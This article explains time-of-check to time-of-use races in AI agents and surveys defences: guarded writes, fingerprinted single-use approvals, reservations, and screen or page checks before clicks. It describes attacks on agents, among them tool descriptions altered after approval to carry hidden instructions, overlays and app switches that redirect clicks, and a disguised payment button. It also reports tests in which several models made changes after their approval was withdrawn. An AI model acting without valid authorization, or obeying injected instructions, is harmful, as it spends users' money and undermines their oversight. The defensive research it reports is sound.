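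In 210,000 test runs, ATR gave the intended result every time. A version guard that responded to any change made the agent plan again even for all 84,000 safe changes. But the runs repeated only 15 different cases and used no language model, and ATR applied the same rules that defined the right answers. The perfect score therefore shows that the software applied its rules correctly, but not whether anyone could write a complete set of rules for real work.

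ATR is also fast, because it skips the conditions that a change can't affect. With 4,093 recorded reads, it took 9.3 microseconds, while a version that tested every condition took 2,596. The difference hardly matters for a single agent, since one step of its reasoning takes far longer than 2.6 milliseconds. ATR also fetches all the required facts again just before the action, so skipping conditions then saves computation but no calls to other services.

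Skipping conditions creates a new risk, because ATR has to know which facts each decision depends on. When Lyu, Ren and colleagues randomly removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the critical links between facts and decisions, 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe actions got through, so nearly every missing link led to an unsafe action. If it isn't clear which facts a decision was based on, they recommend linking it to everything the agent had read, which causes extra checks but misses less. Testing every condition before an important action seems the better default, since a full check adds little overhead.

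ATR's last step is the most useful part for an operator whose service offers only version guards. The software reads the current record, tests the conditions in ordinary code, and then writes only if the version hasn't changed since the read. In the snapshot example, it would read version 18, find that the only change was an audit note, and send the promotion with version 18 in the If-Match header. If the validation failed before the write arrived, the record would move to version 19 and the server would reject the write. This works much like a condition guard, except that it blocks a write needlessly when a harmless change falls in the short gap between the test and the write. Unlike the library that resends an old write without rechecking, it tests the conditions against version 18 first.

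The version check has to cover every record that the conditions use. Lyu, Ren and colleagues tested a refund whose limit was in a separate policy record. They checked the conditions, lowered the limit, and then sent the refund with a guard that checked only the order's version. The refund went through in all 100 repetitions because the order had not changed. When the database also checked the policy record's version in the same transaction, it refused all 100. If the two records are in systems that can't share a transaction, the operator needs a way to reserve the limit until the refund is complete. Without one, Lyu, Ren and colleagues recommend blocking any irreversible action.

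## Keeping approvals and permissions valid until the action happens

Many agents ask a person before they take an important action. This approval is itself a check, because the person judges a request at one moment and the action takes effect later. Suppose an agent in an accounts office proposes to pay £2,400 for invoice 4471. A manager approves at 10:00, and the payment goes out at 11:30. In those 90 minutes, four kinds of change can make the approval wrong:

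- The permission can change, for example if the manager withdraws the approval.
- The action can change, so that the outgoing request has a different amount or account number.
- The content behind a name can change. The request still refers to "the supplier's account on file", but someone has edited that account.
- The tool can change. The agent still calls the same payment tool, but its settings now point to a different service.

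A version guard on the invoice would miss all four, because the invoice record stays the same.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 advisories (public notices of security flaws) from three agent products. In each case, the product did something that the approval didn't cover, and the vendor has since fixed the flaw. In five cases, something changed after the approval, and vendors classed four of these as CWE-367, the Common Weakness Enumeration's entry for time-of-check to time-of-use races. In the other 12, nothing changed after the approval, which had never covered what the product did. For example, one product showed the user a command but not its hidden arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, so the collection gives examples of what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

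### Flaws that vendors have fixed

That product is OpenClaw, an agent program that can run commands on a user's machines. It could queue an action for later delivery to one of them. If the operator tightened the list of permitted commands while the action was queued, it still ran under the old list, according to GCVE's *GHSA-WJ55-88GF-X564* (2026). Version 2026.3.22 fixed this by checking the action against the current list on delivery. As Santos-Grueiro points out, the machine runs the action after delivery, so a short window remains. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.22* rates the flaw as low severity.

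In another OpenClaw flaw, a user's approval of a command that ran a script recorded only the command, so someone could rewrite the script before it ran. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes a first fix on 7 March that covered shell scripts and a few other types. A review the next day found two types it had missed, and the fix of 9 March compares those scripts with a stored snapshot too. A related advisory, OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53*, lists more script runners with the same weakness. A list of recognized script types will probably always be incomplete, so it is safer to refuse a command when the software can't tell which file it will run.

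The code editor Cursor had a similar flaw. It asked the user once to approve each MCP configuration, which specifies a command to run, and then identified approved configurations by name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that anyone who could edit the configuration file, such as a colleague with access to a shared repository, could replace the command without triggering a new prompt. They reported this on 16 July 2025, and on 29 July Cursor released a fix that triggers a new prompt after any change to the configuration, even an added space. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected.

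A server can also change a tool's description after the user has accepted the tool, as Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* warned in April 2025. The model reads the description, so the new version can contain hidden instructions. These are prompt injection, but they reach the model because the software still relies on the user's acceptance of the earlier description. Invariant Labs advises storing a hash of the accepted description and comparing it with the current description's hash before each use. A hash is a short string computed from data, and with a secure method any change to the data gives a different string.

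Storing the server's address is not enough, because the server's owner can change what it returns without changing the user's repository, so no review takes place (Red Hat, 2026). A hash of the description does not detect a change to a remote server's code if the description stays the same. For a tool that runs locally, the operator can also pin the version of the whole package. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* calls the root cause of these problems "checked once, trusted forever" and also finds it in add-on packages, where software checks a signature at installation and relies on it in every later use.

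### Tying an approval to the exact action

A hash can serve as a fingerprint of the whole action. For the payment, it could cover:

`hash(operation, amount, currency, account number, invoice contents, tool configuration)`

The software stores this value with the manager's approval. At 11:30, ordinary code computes it again from the outgoing request and compares the two. If the account number has changed, the values differ and the software asks the manager for approval again.

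The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the result. When an OpenClaw user chose "Allow Always" for one exact command, OpenClaw stored the program but not its arguments, so the approval also covered other uses of that program. The approver must also see everything the fingerprint covers. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) describes an OpenClaw approval screen that showed very long commands in shortened form, while the product ran them in full. A fingerprint of the full command would have matched what ran, even though the user had never seen the end of it.

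The program should also send or run the same copy of the invoice file that it hashed, since reopening the file by name would reintroduce the old file-system race.

An approval can also expire or be limited to a single use. If the manager's approval expires at the end of the day, a forgotten request can't go out next week. If the software marks the approval as used when it pays, a repeated request can't trigger a second payment. *ZeroGate* (2026) combines these limits with a fingerprint in a gate that compares a signed approval with the outgoing request and records the approval as used before sending anything.

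| What happens after 10:00 | What stops the wrong payment |
|---|---|
| The account number in the request changes | The fingerprint of the request |
| Someone replaces the invoice file | The hash of the file's contents |
| The tool's settings change | The hash of the configuration |
| The agent sends the request twice | Single use |
| The request sits in a queue until next week | Expiry |
| The manager withdraws the approval | Reading the approval's status as part of the payment |

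The last row needs a separate measure, because a withdrawal changes none of the data in the fingerprint.

### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

An agent could look up the approval again before acting. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks whose instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, someone withdrew the approval or changed a fact behind it. The agent received no signal, received a notice along with its next result, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often it completed the task with an unauthorized change:

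| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. Without a signal, an agent could not discover some of the changes. In 14 of the 36 runs, however, the agent's ordinary tools would have revealed the change, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorized change in eight of those 14.

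Notices worked well for the three strongest models. Qwen failed 15 times, and in 12 of those failures it sent the write together with the preceding step, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this failure. In three customer service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change. All the models except Qwen made the unauthorized change in every run, and τ-bench still gave them full scores because it checks only the final database.

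LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it. Version 1.4.4 then runs the call without rereading the approval policy or the outside state, so the model gets no chance to notice if either has changed. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during such pauses, and LangChain applied all 28 of the resulting unauthorized writes. None went through in the matching runs with one check in front of the tool and another inside the service.

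### When permission and action are in separate services

It is safest to read an approval's status inside the write itself, but the approval is often stored in a different system. Zheng and colleagues tested this case in their PostgreSQL experiment. Their software checked permission with an authorization service, then made a conditional write that tested everything except permission. Under forced timing, 9.1% of decisions, or one in eleven, led to unsafe writes. Somebody revoked permission in one of the eleven situations, so the method probably failed every time the revocation came between the check and the write.

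Under random timing, the worst result was 0.5%, or two writes in 400 attempts. As with the recheck in the same study, the rate is low because the gap is very short. A person who is about to lose access may be able to lengthen the gap by delaying an action that has already passed its check. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the write path validate a token representing the permission decision.

Santos-Grueiro built a version of this called CommitGate. When the agent is ready to act, the approval service checks the approval and issues a reservation, a pass that is valid for one exact action, for one use and for a short time. The service that makes the change validates the pass and marks it as used in the same transaction as the write. A test with separate approval and ticket services compared this with simpler methods, and each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs:

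| When someone withdraws the approval | If-Match on the ticket | Recheck both services, then write | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final check | Writes | Stops | Stops |
| After the final check | Writes | Writes | Stops |

If-Match fails here because the ticket's version hasn't changed. The result for reservations has an important limit, since every withdrawal in this test came before the approval service had issued the pass. A withdrawal after that point doesn't cancel the pass. If a pass lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, an action can still go through for up to

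`τ + 2ε`

seconds after the approval service issues the pass. A one-second pass for the £2,400 payment would therefore leave the manager's withdrawal without effect for about a second at most.

Passes that expire very quickly block actions needlessly. On one cloud machine, with 16 clients working on different records, 95.5% of actions finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and all finished within one second. CommitGate took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler authorizer that used the same reservations, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

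### Combining parts of different approvals

When a system holds several approvals, code can wrongly combine them. Suppose the manager approves payment of an invoice to the supplier's account A. The supplier's record then changes to account B, and the manager approves a new request for B but withdraws that approval after becoming suspicious. The approval for A is still live. If the code checks separately whether any approval for the invoice is live and whether any approval names the current account, both checks pass, even though no live approval covers a payment to B.

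Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorization, requires a single approval J to pass every test t:

`∃J ∀t: J passes t`

The faulty code satisfies only a weaker condition, in which a different approval may pass each test:

`∀t ∃J: J passes t`

The tests check whether the approval is live, whether the facts behind it are current, whether required earlier steps are complete, whether the request is the approved one, and whether the workflow is still allowed to proceed. If one approval fails, another that passes every test is enough. A computer-checked proof shows that a service following the rule never commits a change without such an approval. The proof assumes that the policy lists every relevant fact and that every write passes through the protected service. Approvals were mixed only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so there is no evidence yet of how often this happens in practice.

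### Approvals that depend on a shared budget

An approval can also become invalid because someone else has used the money. Suppose the department has spent £7,000 of a £10,000 budget when the manager receives the £2,400 request. While the request is pending, another agent pays a £1,500 bill. Each payment fits the budget on its own, but together they bring spending to £10,900. The two payments may involve different accounts and invoices, in which case version guards on those records won't detect the conflict.

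*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes MasuGate, a system for such cases. Policy authors write rules such as the budget limit, and each tool declares which shared facts it reads and changes. MasuGate keeps those facts from changing between the decision and the write. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. MasuGate let through exactly 50, while the policy engine Cedar, which received the amount spent as part of each request, let through an average of 81.

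When an approval takes a long time, MasuGate can either check the budget again at the end or reserve the money at the start. Rechecking would let the £1,500 bill through and then refuse the £2,400 payment the manager had just approved. Reserving would set the £2,400 aside and refuse the £1,500 bill. Both keep spending within the limit, but only reserving preserves the manager's decision. In a test designed to make payments compete for the same budget, rechecking lost every pending approval and reserving lost none.

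Fewer unrelated transfers finish during the approval wait with reservations than with retesting. With 64 teams and a one-second wait, the shares were 12.4% and 18.0%. A reservation also holds money for a request that the manager may reject, so it should expire.

Peng and Wu also simulated 256 purchases with several limits at once and compared MasuGate with two existing systems for governing agents:

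| System | Purchases completed | Completed without valid authorization | Approvals preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 41.4 | 1.6 |
| MasuGate with retesting | 70.6 | 0 | 4.4 |
| MasuGate with reservations | 70.6 | 0 | 13.8 |

These figures are averages over five runs of a script that didn't use a language model. Microsoft's toolkit protected the daily cost limit that it managed itself, but its decisions about team budgets and stock went out of date before the purchase. MasuGate's guarantee similarly doesn't cover an administrator's script that changes the budget directly.

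### The cost of exact approvals

An outside payment provider usually can't join the operator's database transaction, so *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) puts the last check in trusted software that holds the provider's credentials. The agent never holds them, because it could then bypass the check. The user approves a list of exact actions. AID-Guard issues a single-use permission for each one and checks the exact request again at the moment of submission. If the approval depends on a record that can change, the provider must also enforce the approved version or a lock. If the provider's reply is lost, the permission stays in use until the outcome is known, so a second attempt can't reuse it.

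Tong and colleagues ran 210 trials in the test mode of the payment company Stripe, and every result matched the one they had specified in advance. They also tried 20 attacks that took effect after another defence had admitted an action, for example by substituting a different request or changing the provider's state. Without AID-Guard, these attacks produced 12 unsafe effects and four duplicates, and the provider rejected the other four. AID-Guard blocked all 20 and allowed all eight valid actions. In a separate test with an agent fully under an attacker's control, it blocked all 44 unauthorized proposals and admitted 44 legitimate ones.

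Exact approvals also stopped agents from completing many ordinary tasks. With AID-Guard, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 tasks instead of 41, and Qwen3 Max completed 25 instead of 42. The approved list came from the benchmark's reference solutions, and most of the additional failures happened because the agent called an approved function with different arguments. Some of those arguments may have been just as good, but AID-Guard can't detect that. The prototype also raised the median time per action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds.

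A looser form of approval recovered part of the loss. It checked the type of each argument instead of requiring an exact value, and allowed three uses. In a new set of runs, DeepSeek completed 22 tasks with the looser approvals and 12 with exact ones, while Qwen completed 26 and 17, respectively. None of the 864 attack runs across the tested forms caused an unsafe effect. Tong and colleagues caution that model output varied between runs, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the looser rule.

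### Asking again without wearing people out

In an office, each of those argument mismatches could become another question for the manager. A person who sees many trivial questions may start approving them without reading, and the approval then protects very little. Neither Santos-Grueiro nor Tong and colleagues measured how people respond to repeated prompts, so operators have to judge for themselves how often to ask for approval.

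Many rechecks don't need a person. Code can test whether an approval has expired or been withdrawn and whether the budget still has room. The system needs to ask the manager again only when something the manager judged has changed, and it should show the old and new values side by side. A new account number is worth asking about, but a new note on the supplier's record usually isn't. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with LangChain, the policy tied each approval to the whole record, and 16 of the 69 refusals came after a change to a field the agent hadn't read.

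Cursor's rule of asking again after even an added space suits a configuration file, though it looks excessive by this standard. Such files change rarely, and a byte-by-byte comparison is hard to get wrong, while code that decides which edits are harmless could overlook a dangerous one. For a record that changes many times a day, it is better to list the fields that matter and fingerprint only those.

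A manager can also approve a limited series of actions, such as up to three payments of at most £3,000 each to account A before Friday. The software must still check each payment against those limits and check that the approval is still valid. The approval can last all day while each reservation lasts only one second, so that a slow agent doesn't have to ask the manager again but withdrawing the approval still takes effect quickly.

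## Protecting clicks on web pages and desktops

Version guards, condition guards and reservations all need a service that can refuse a request. An agent that works through a screen often has no such service to call and can only click and type. Unlike a request to a shop's server, a click can't include a condition such as "at no more than $600".

Agents choose what to click in one of two ways. In coordinate targeting, the model picks a position on a screenshot, such as 600 pixels across and 400 down, and the operating system delivers the click to whatever is there when the click arrives. In element targeting, the agent picks a button or link from the browser's internal description of the page, and the click goes to that element even if it has moved. Neither method checks whether the facts behind the decision, such as the price, have changed. Software can inspect the screen shortly before the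 click, but neither browsers nor desktop systems offer a single operation that checks the screen and clicks.

An ordinary phone call is enough to cause an error. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap: Action Rebinding Attacks against Android GUI Agents*, describe an agent that is about to tap the button that sends a message. A call comes in, the call screen replaces the messaging app, and the tap answers the phone. (The paper shares its main title with Lilienthal and Hong's study of successive tool calls.)

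Attackers exploited misplaced clicks long before there were agents. In clickjacking, called tapjacking on touchscreens, an attacker tricks a person into pressing something they didn't mean to, usually with a hidden or disguised layer. These attacks have to get past a person who, as Xu points out, watches the screen continuously and can notice a sudden change. A person may miss a change made a fraction of a second before the click, but an agent working from a single screenshot can miss one made several seconds earlier.

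### How ten browser agents handled changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for DynWeb and on five real websites. The cases cover three kinds of change:

- **Layout.** Something appears or moves. For example, a subscription pop-up covers the link to an article, or a rotating display moves on to the next advertisement.
- **Data.** The page looks much the same, but a value changes. The ticket price rises, or the last item in stock sells out.
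- **Expiry.** A one-time password or a CAPTCHA stops being valid before the agent submits it.

The real cases were rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people edit at once. The table shows how many cases led each agent into an error:

| Agents | Layout (5 cases) | Data (7 cases) | Expiry (2 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
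| Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Each of the other seven | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The three agents that resisted layout changes use element targeting. If the intended link was still on the page, the click reached it. If the link was gone, the click usually failed instead of landing on something else. How an agent clicks mattered more than what it reads. Midscene, an agent that reads the page's structure but clicks on coordinates, failed every layout case.

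Element targeting did not protect against the other two kinds of change, because the agent still pressed the right button at the wrong price or typed an expired code into the right field. It also depends on a reliable way to identify the element. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that controls can share a name, move, or disappear and be recreated, so neither a label nor a position in the page's structure proves that a button is the same one. File systems that reuse inode numbers create the same difficulty. The paper's software, developed by Microsoft Research for desktop agents, does not perform the action if it can't find the original element, and never uses a similarly named one instead.

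The DynWeb results show what happens when a page changes, but they don't measure how often agents encounter such changes. The nine built pages always changed on a fixed schedule. The two live-price cases asked the agent to report a price, not to click anything. An agent that takes ten seconds to answer will nearly always be slightly behind a price that updates every few seconds, so failing those cases is weak evidence about safety. The evidence on expiry is also limited, since there were only two cases, both on built pages.

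*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 failures to screen evidence that was nonexistent, out of date or not tied to the live target. Outdated screens account for only some of these, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much they matter in real software. The category also includes a tool that always reported the same screen size, whatever the real display.

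### Watching the page while the agent plans

Jiang and colleagues built a validator that records changes to the page while the model is thinking. It works in four steps:

1. When the software captures the page for the model, it also starts two monitors that are built into modern browsers. One records parts of the page that appear or disappear, changes to text, and changes to properties that affect what an element does, such as a link's destination. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
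2. The model plans its action while the monitors run.
3. Just before the action, the validator looks at the records.
4. If there are none, the action goes ahead. If there are any, the validator cancels the action and alerts the user.

They tested the validator on a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. The failure rate fell from 100% to 0%, and the validator added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. In a separate test, they added a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions, but this made no measurable difference because the model still had only the old page to reason from.

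The validator doesn't make the check and the click atomic, because they are still two separate commands and the monitors report changes with a slight delay. Jiang and colleagues measured the remaining window at about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. The shorter window greatly reduces the risk from accidental changes. If a price changes at random once a minute on average, the chance that it changes is 15% during ten seconds and 0.2% during 0.13 seconds. In 2,000 further trials designed to stress the remaining window, five changes still got through. That rate is low, but the history of file-system races is a reason not to treat it as a guarantee against an attacker.

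Operators also need to know how many tasks were completed, but the test that showed the fall to 0% counted only errors. A validator that cancelled every action would have scored just as well. Cancelling the submission of an expired login code, for example, prevents a pointless attempt, but the user still isn't logged in.

The page is also only a copy of data on the shop's server. If the price rises on the server and the page doesn't update, the monitors have no change to record. Only the server can close that part of the gap, for example with a condition guard on the order.

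### Comparing the screen before the click

A monitor inside the browser can't detect another program's window in front of it. Xu studied this problem on a Linux desktop, where a malicious program runs with an ordinary user's rights. The study introduces DesktopTOCTOU-Bench, a set of 50 scenarios covering files, messages, system settings, data access and administrator rights. The trials that Xu reports used three tasks for each class of attack, with 15 repeats. The table shows how often a click went to the attacker's target when there was no defence:

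| Class of attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overlay covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A window appears over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| The web page changes invisibly | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The models aimed at slightly different points on the button, and Qwen's clicks happened to fall just outside the window, so its 0% doesn't mean that it noticed the window. Smaller overlays never redirected Claude's clicks, although a dialog in the middle of the screen usually stopped Claude from continuing the task.

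Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and makes three comparisons with the first:

- The software compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target, using a standard measure of structural similarity. It cancels the click if the score falls below 0.92, where 1 means identical.
- It cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere on the screen have changed noticeably.
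- It looks for new windows with suspicious words in their titles, such as "security" or "alert".

With Claude, the defence stopped all 180 attacks that changed the visible screen and took less than 0.1 seconds per click. No single comparison would have been enough, because the square around the target caught every window that appeared over the button, but banners in a corner showed up only in the rest of the screen. The result was the same with GPT-4o. With Qwen, the defence stopped 44 of 45 full-screen attacks, which is 97.8%, although Xu's table gives 99.3%. In the remaining trial, the model took 35 seconds, and the overlay had disappeared by then.

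The defence let through 44 of 45 invisible changes to a web page, in which the button looked the same but did something else. Xu suggests adding a check of the page's internal structure but did not build one. The page validator and the screen comparison therefore cover different weaknesses, and an agent that uses a browser on a shared desktop may need both.

The 180 trials cover only three tasks with three styles of overlay and three tasks with a window over a button. The threat is also narrower than the one in DynWeb, where any website the agent visits can change its own page. Here, the attacker is a program that already runs with the user's rights. Such a program can often read or change the user's files directly, so protecting the agent's clicks removes only one of the program's options.

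Comparing two screenshots also can't reveal a deception that was there from the start. Jones and colleagues tested OpenAI's browser agent Operator on a simulated blog page where a harmless-looking button triggered a payment. They call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, but in their scenario nothing has to change between the screenshot and the click. They recommend checking that the button does what it appears to do at the moment of the click, and asking the user to log in again before a payment. They reported the problem to OpenAI, which has since added mitigations.

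### Clicks that land in another app

On Android, another app can replace the one on screen between the agent's check and its tap. The system sends a tap to whatever is at that point on the screen, and the agents Qian and colleagues tested did not verify which app would receive it. An app with no sensitive permissions could therefore cause an agent to use another app, for example to send a text message or install software.

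The study covered six open-source agents and 15 tasks. The average delay between observation and action ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Attacks that needed a single tap worked every time. Across all tasks, including multi-step ones, attacks succeeded in 80 of the 88 supported combinations of agent and task. Antivirus scanners flagged nothing, because the malicious app never performed the forbidden operation itself.

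Two common safety measures made the problem worse because they lengthen the gap between check and use. One is making the agent reason for longer before it acts. The other is having a second model review each click, which Xu estimates would add about five seconds. Restricting an agent to certain apps didn't help, because the malicious app was the permitted one, and the agent quickly returned to it and became exposed again.

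The agents refused an unrelated confirmation dialog in 59 of 60 trials, but they accepted the dialog in 34 of 60 when the malicious app had first made it look like part of the task. A confirmation dialog is therefore weak protection for an important action if the agent can answer it on the user's behalf.

Qian and colleagues call for new defences but don't test one. One option is for ordinary code to check, just before the tap, that the app in front is still the one in the screenshot. This would catch both the incoming phone call and a malicious switch between apps, though the app could still change in the short time between the check and the tap.

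### Clicks blocked by harmless changes

Web pages change all the time for reasons that don't matter to the agent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other moving parts can trigger their validator unnecessarily, but they don't measure how often this happens. If a page produces one recorded change every five seconds on average, and the agent plans for ten seconds, the chance that the validator cancels the action is

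`1 − e^(−10/5) ≈ 86%`

The agent would need more than seven attempts on average to make a single click. The global guard in Zheng and colleagues' database tests had the same weakness.

Xu tested for false alarms in only 30 trials without an attack, and none led to a cancelled click. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. Elsewhere in the study, an ordinary browser animation triggered the defence in one of the 45 trials with invisible page changes. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per click would interrupt about 39% of 50-click tasks.

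The 0.2% threshold is also very strict. On a 1920-by-1080-pixel screen, it is an area of about 64 by 64 pixels, roughly the size of a large icon. A small video playing in a corner could block every click. Xu's figures come from a quiet Linux desktop, and Xu advises recalibrating the thresholds for other systems.

Wang and colleagues use a looser test. Before a click on coordinates, their software checks that the windows have kept their positions and order, and that the same window is active. Before an action on an element, it checks that the element is the same one and can still accept the action. If either check fails, the software sends no input. After a failed layout check, it also returns a new screenshot so the agent can plan again.

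In 1,083 runs of ordinary desktop tasks with GPT-5.4, 88 of 10,783 calls (0.8%) failed because something was out of date, or about one per 12 runs. Some of these failures were probably not false alarms, because the agent's own earlier actions had changed the screen. This kind of check therefore rarely interrupts normal work. The test didn't measure how much protection it gives, since no attacker took part and Wang and colleagues don't report how many harmful changes the checks would miss.

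| Method | What it compares | What it misses | Evidence on needless blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page validator (Jiang and colleagues) | Page structure, text and element sizes | Other programs' windows | Not measured |
| Screen comparison (Xu) | Two screenshots and the list of windows | Changes with no visible effect | None in 30 trials, one in 45 others |
| Layout and element checks (Wang and colleagues) | Window layout, or the element's identity | For coordinate clicks, changes inside a window | At most 0.8% of calls |

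All three methods can miss a change on the server that doesn't appear on the screen. None of the studies tests its method on a balanced set of harmful and harmless changes, as Zheng and colleagues did for databases, so their results don't show which method best balances the two kinds of error.

An operator can avoid many needless blocks by checking only what the action depends on. For the ticket, ordinary code could read the page again just before the click and confirm that the buy button is the same element, that nothing covers it, and that the price beside it is still at most $600. The page could still change between the check and the click, and someone has to write the conditions for each kind of page. That effort is easiest to justify for the few clicks that spend money, delete something or send a message.

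### Updating a click instead of cancelling it

When the software cancels a click, the agent has to plan again, and the page may change again while it does. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested software that instead keeps the model's decision and updates the details just before acting. If the model has decided to press a button, for example, the software finds the button's current position and clicks there.

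They compared three responses to a change that occurred while the model was working. The software could carry out the original action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or update the action. These are the successes in 100 trials with the model Qwen3.8-27B:

| Change while the model decides | Original action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
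| A balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps once and then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code is replaced once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A banner moves a button once | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

Rerunning the model worked only when the screen changed once and then stayed still. In the first row, the original click would still have hit the balloon, but the balloon had drifted too far by the time the second run finished, so rerunning the model turned a success into a failure. A second run added as much as 6.1 seconds, while an update took about a thousandth of a second.

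Updating also works for some expired values. In the fourth row, the software typed the new login code into the field the model had already chosen. This is more useful than a validator that only detects that the old code is gone.

The scores of 0 and 100 come from simple, artificial tasks in which nearly every trial went the same way, so real pages would give more mixed results. With a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, updating raised success on a moving balloon from 0 to 69. Each task also had its own rules for updating. Chen and Wang considered using another model to decide what to update, but this would bring back the delay that the method avoids.

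Updating can't repair a decision that is no longer right. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reversed while the model was thinking, so the agent had to make a new decision. Updating also doesn't help when the relevant information disappears before the agent sees it, when the screen changes after the software has fixed the action, or when the action arrives after a deadline.

An operator also has to choose which details the software may update. Updating a button's position is usually safe if the software can confirm that it is the same button. But changing $500 to $700 in a pending order would let the harmful purchase go through, so the software should check details such as price against the user's limit rather than simply update them.

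### What browsers would have to add

Only the browser can close the last part of the gap between checking a web page and clicking on it, because it controls both the page and the delivery of the click. Jiang and colleagues propose two functions that browsers could offer to agents.

The agent's software could ask the browser for a kind of lock on part of the page, held only for the final check and the click. During that time, the browser would suspend changes to that part, including new overlays, and leave the rest of the page running.

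With a conditional click, the software would send the click along with the expected details, such as the button's identity, its position and certain properties of the page. The browser would click only if the live page matched all of them. Otherwise it would report what had changed, and the agent could look at the page again.

The conditional click is the closest equivalent to a guarded database write. Its usefulness would depend on what the description covers. Requiring the exact price would cause the same needless blocks as a version guard. The browser could test for "price at most $600" only if it knew which text on the page was the price.

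Neither function would cover everything. Another program's window can still appear in front of the browser, a login code can expire on the server while the page is frozen, and the price on a frozen page may already be out of date.

Browser makers are working on a different approach called WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a site describe its functions as tools, so an agent can call "buy ticket" directly instead of finding and clicking a button. Websites can try it in a public trial that began with Chrome 149 (Chrome for Developers, 2026). Google's overview of WebMCP, last updated on 7 October 2026, does not describe a conditional click or a way to freeze a page.

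The standard is still experimental. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) lists versions 149 to 156 for the trial in WebView, the component Android apps use to display web pages, with release planned for version 157. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page announces a separate trial that expires on 17 November 2026. In *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026), Chrome for Developers promised that Gemini in Chrome, Google's assistant in the browser, would support WebMCP "soon".

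WebMCP could still solve part of the problem. A tool call doesn't target a point on the screen, so an overlay or a shifted layout can't redirect it. A site can also define inputs for each tool, so a shop could accept a maximum price and have its server enforce it as a condition guard. But Google's overview doesn't require such conditions, so a tool that accepts only the name of the flight would leave the same gap as the button it replaces.

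The protection also depends on the site being honest, because the site writes the tools. A hostile page could misdescribe what a tool does. With a shop that the user trusts, an operator can check whether a price limit works by calling the tool from a test account and setting the limit below the current price. If the order goes through, the limit gives no protection.

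## Coordinating several agents that change the same things

When several agents work on the same system, one agent can change something between another agent's check and the action that depends on it. A guard protects only one action, so several actions can each pass their guards and still produce a wrong result together. Lyu and colleagues measured such a case while building CoAgent, software that coordinates agents sharing files, documents or servers.

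### Two successful agents and a bad copy

In the incident described earlier, a repair agent fixed three deployments on a Kubernetes cluster while a second agent created a fourth with the same bad software image. The fourth was a canary for one of the three, a service called geo. A canary is a trial copy of a service that receives a small share of live traffic before a full release. The second agent had to read geo's current image and use it for the canary.

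| Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | Repair | Lists the deployments and finds three with the bad image |
| 4.5 s | Canary | Reads geo's image, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 s | Canary | Creates the canary with that image |
| 8.2 s | Repair | Fixes its three deployments |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. The canary had no running copies yet, so no alarm went off, and it would have started serving users at the next release.

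If the repair agent had worked first, the canary agent would have copied a good image. If the canary agent had worked first, the repair agent would have found four bad deployments and fixed them all. Either order would have ended with a good canary, so the agents' combined work was not serializable, meaning that doing the same jobs one after the other, in any order, would not have produced the same result.

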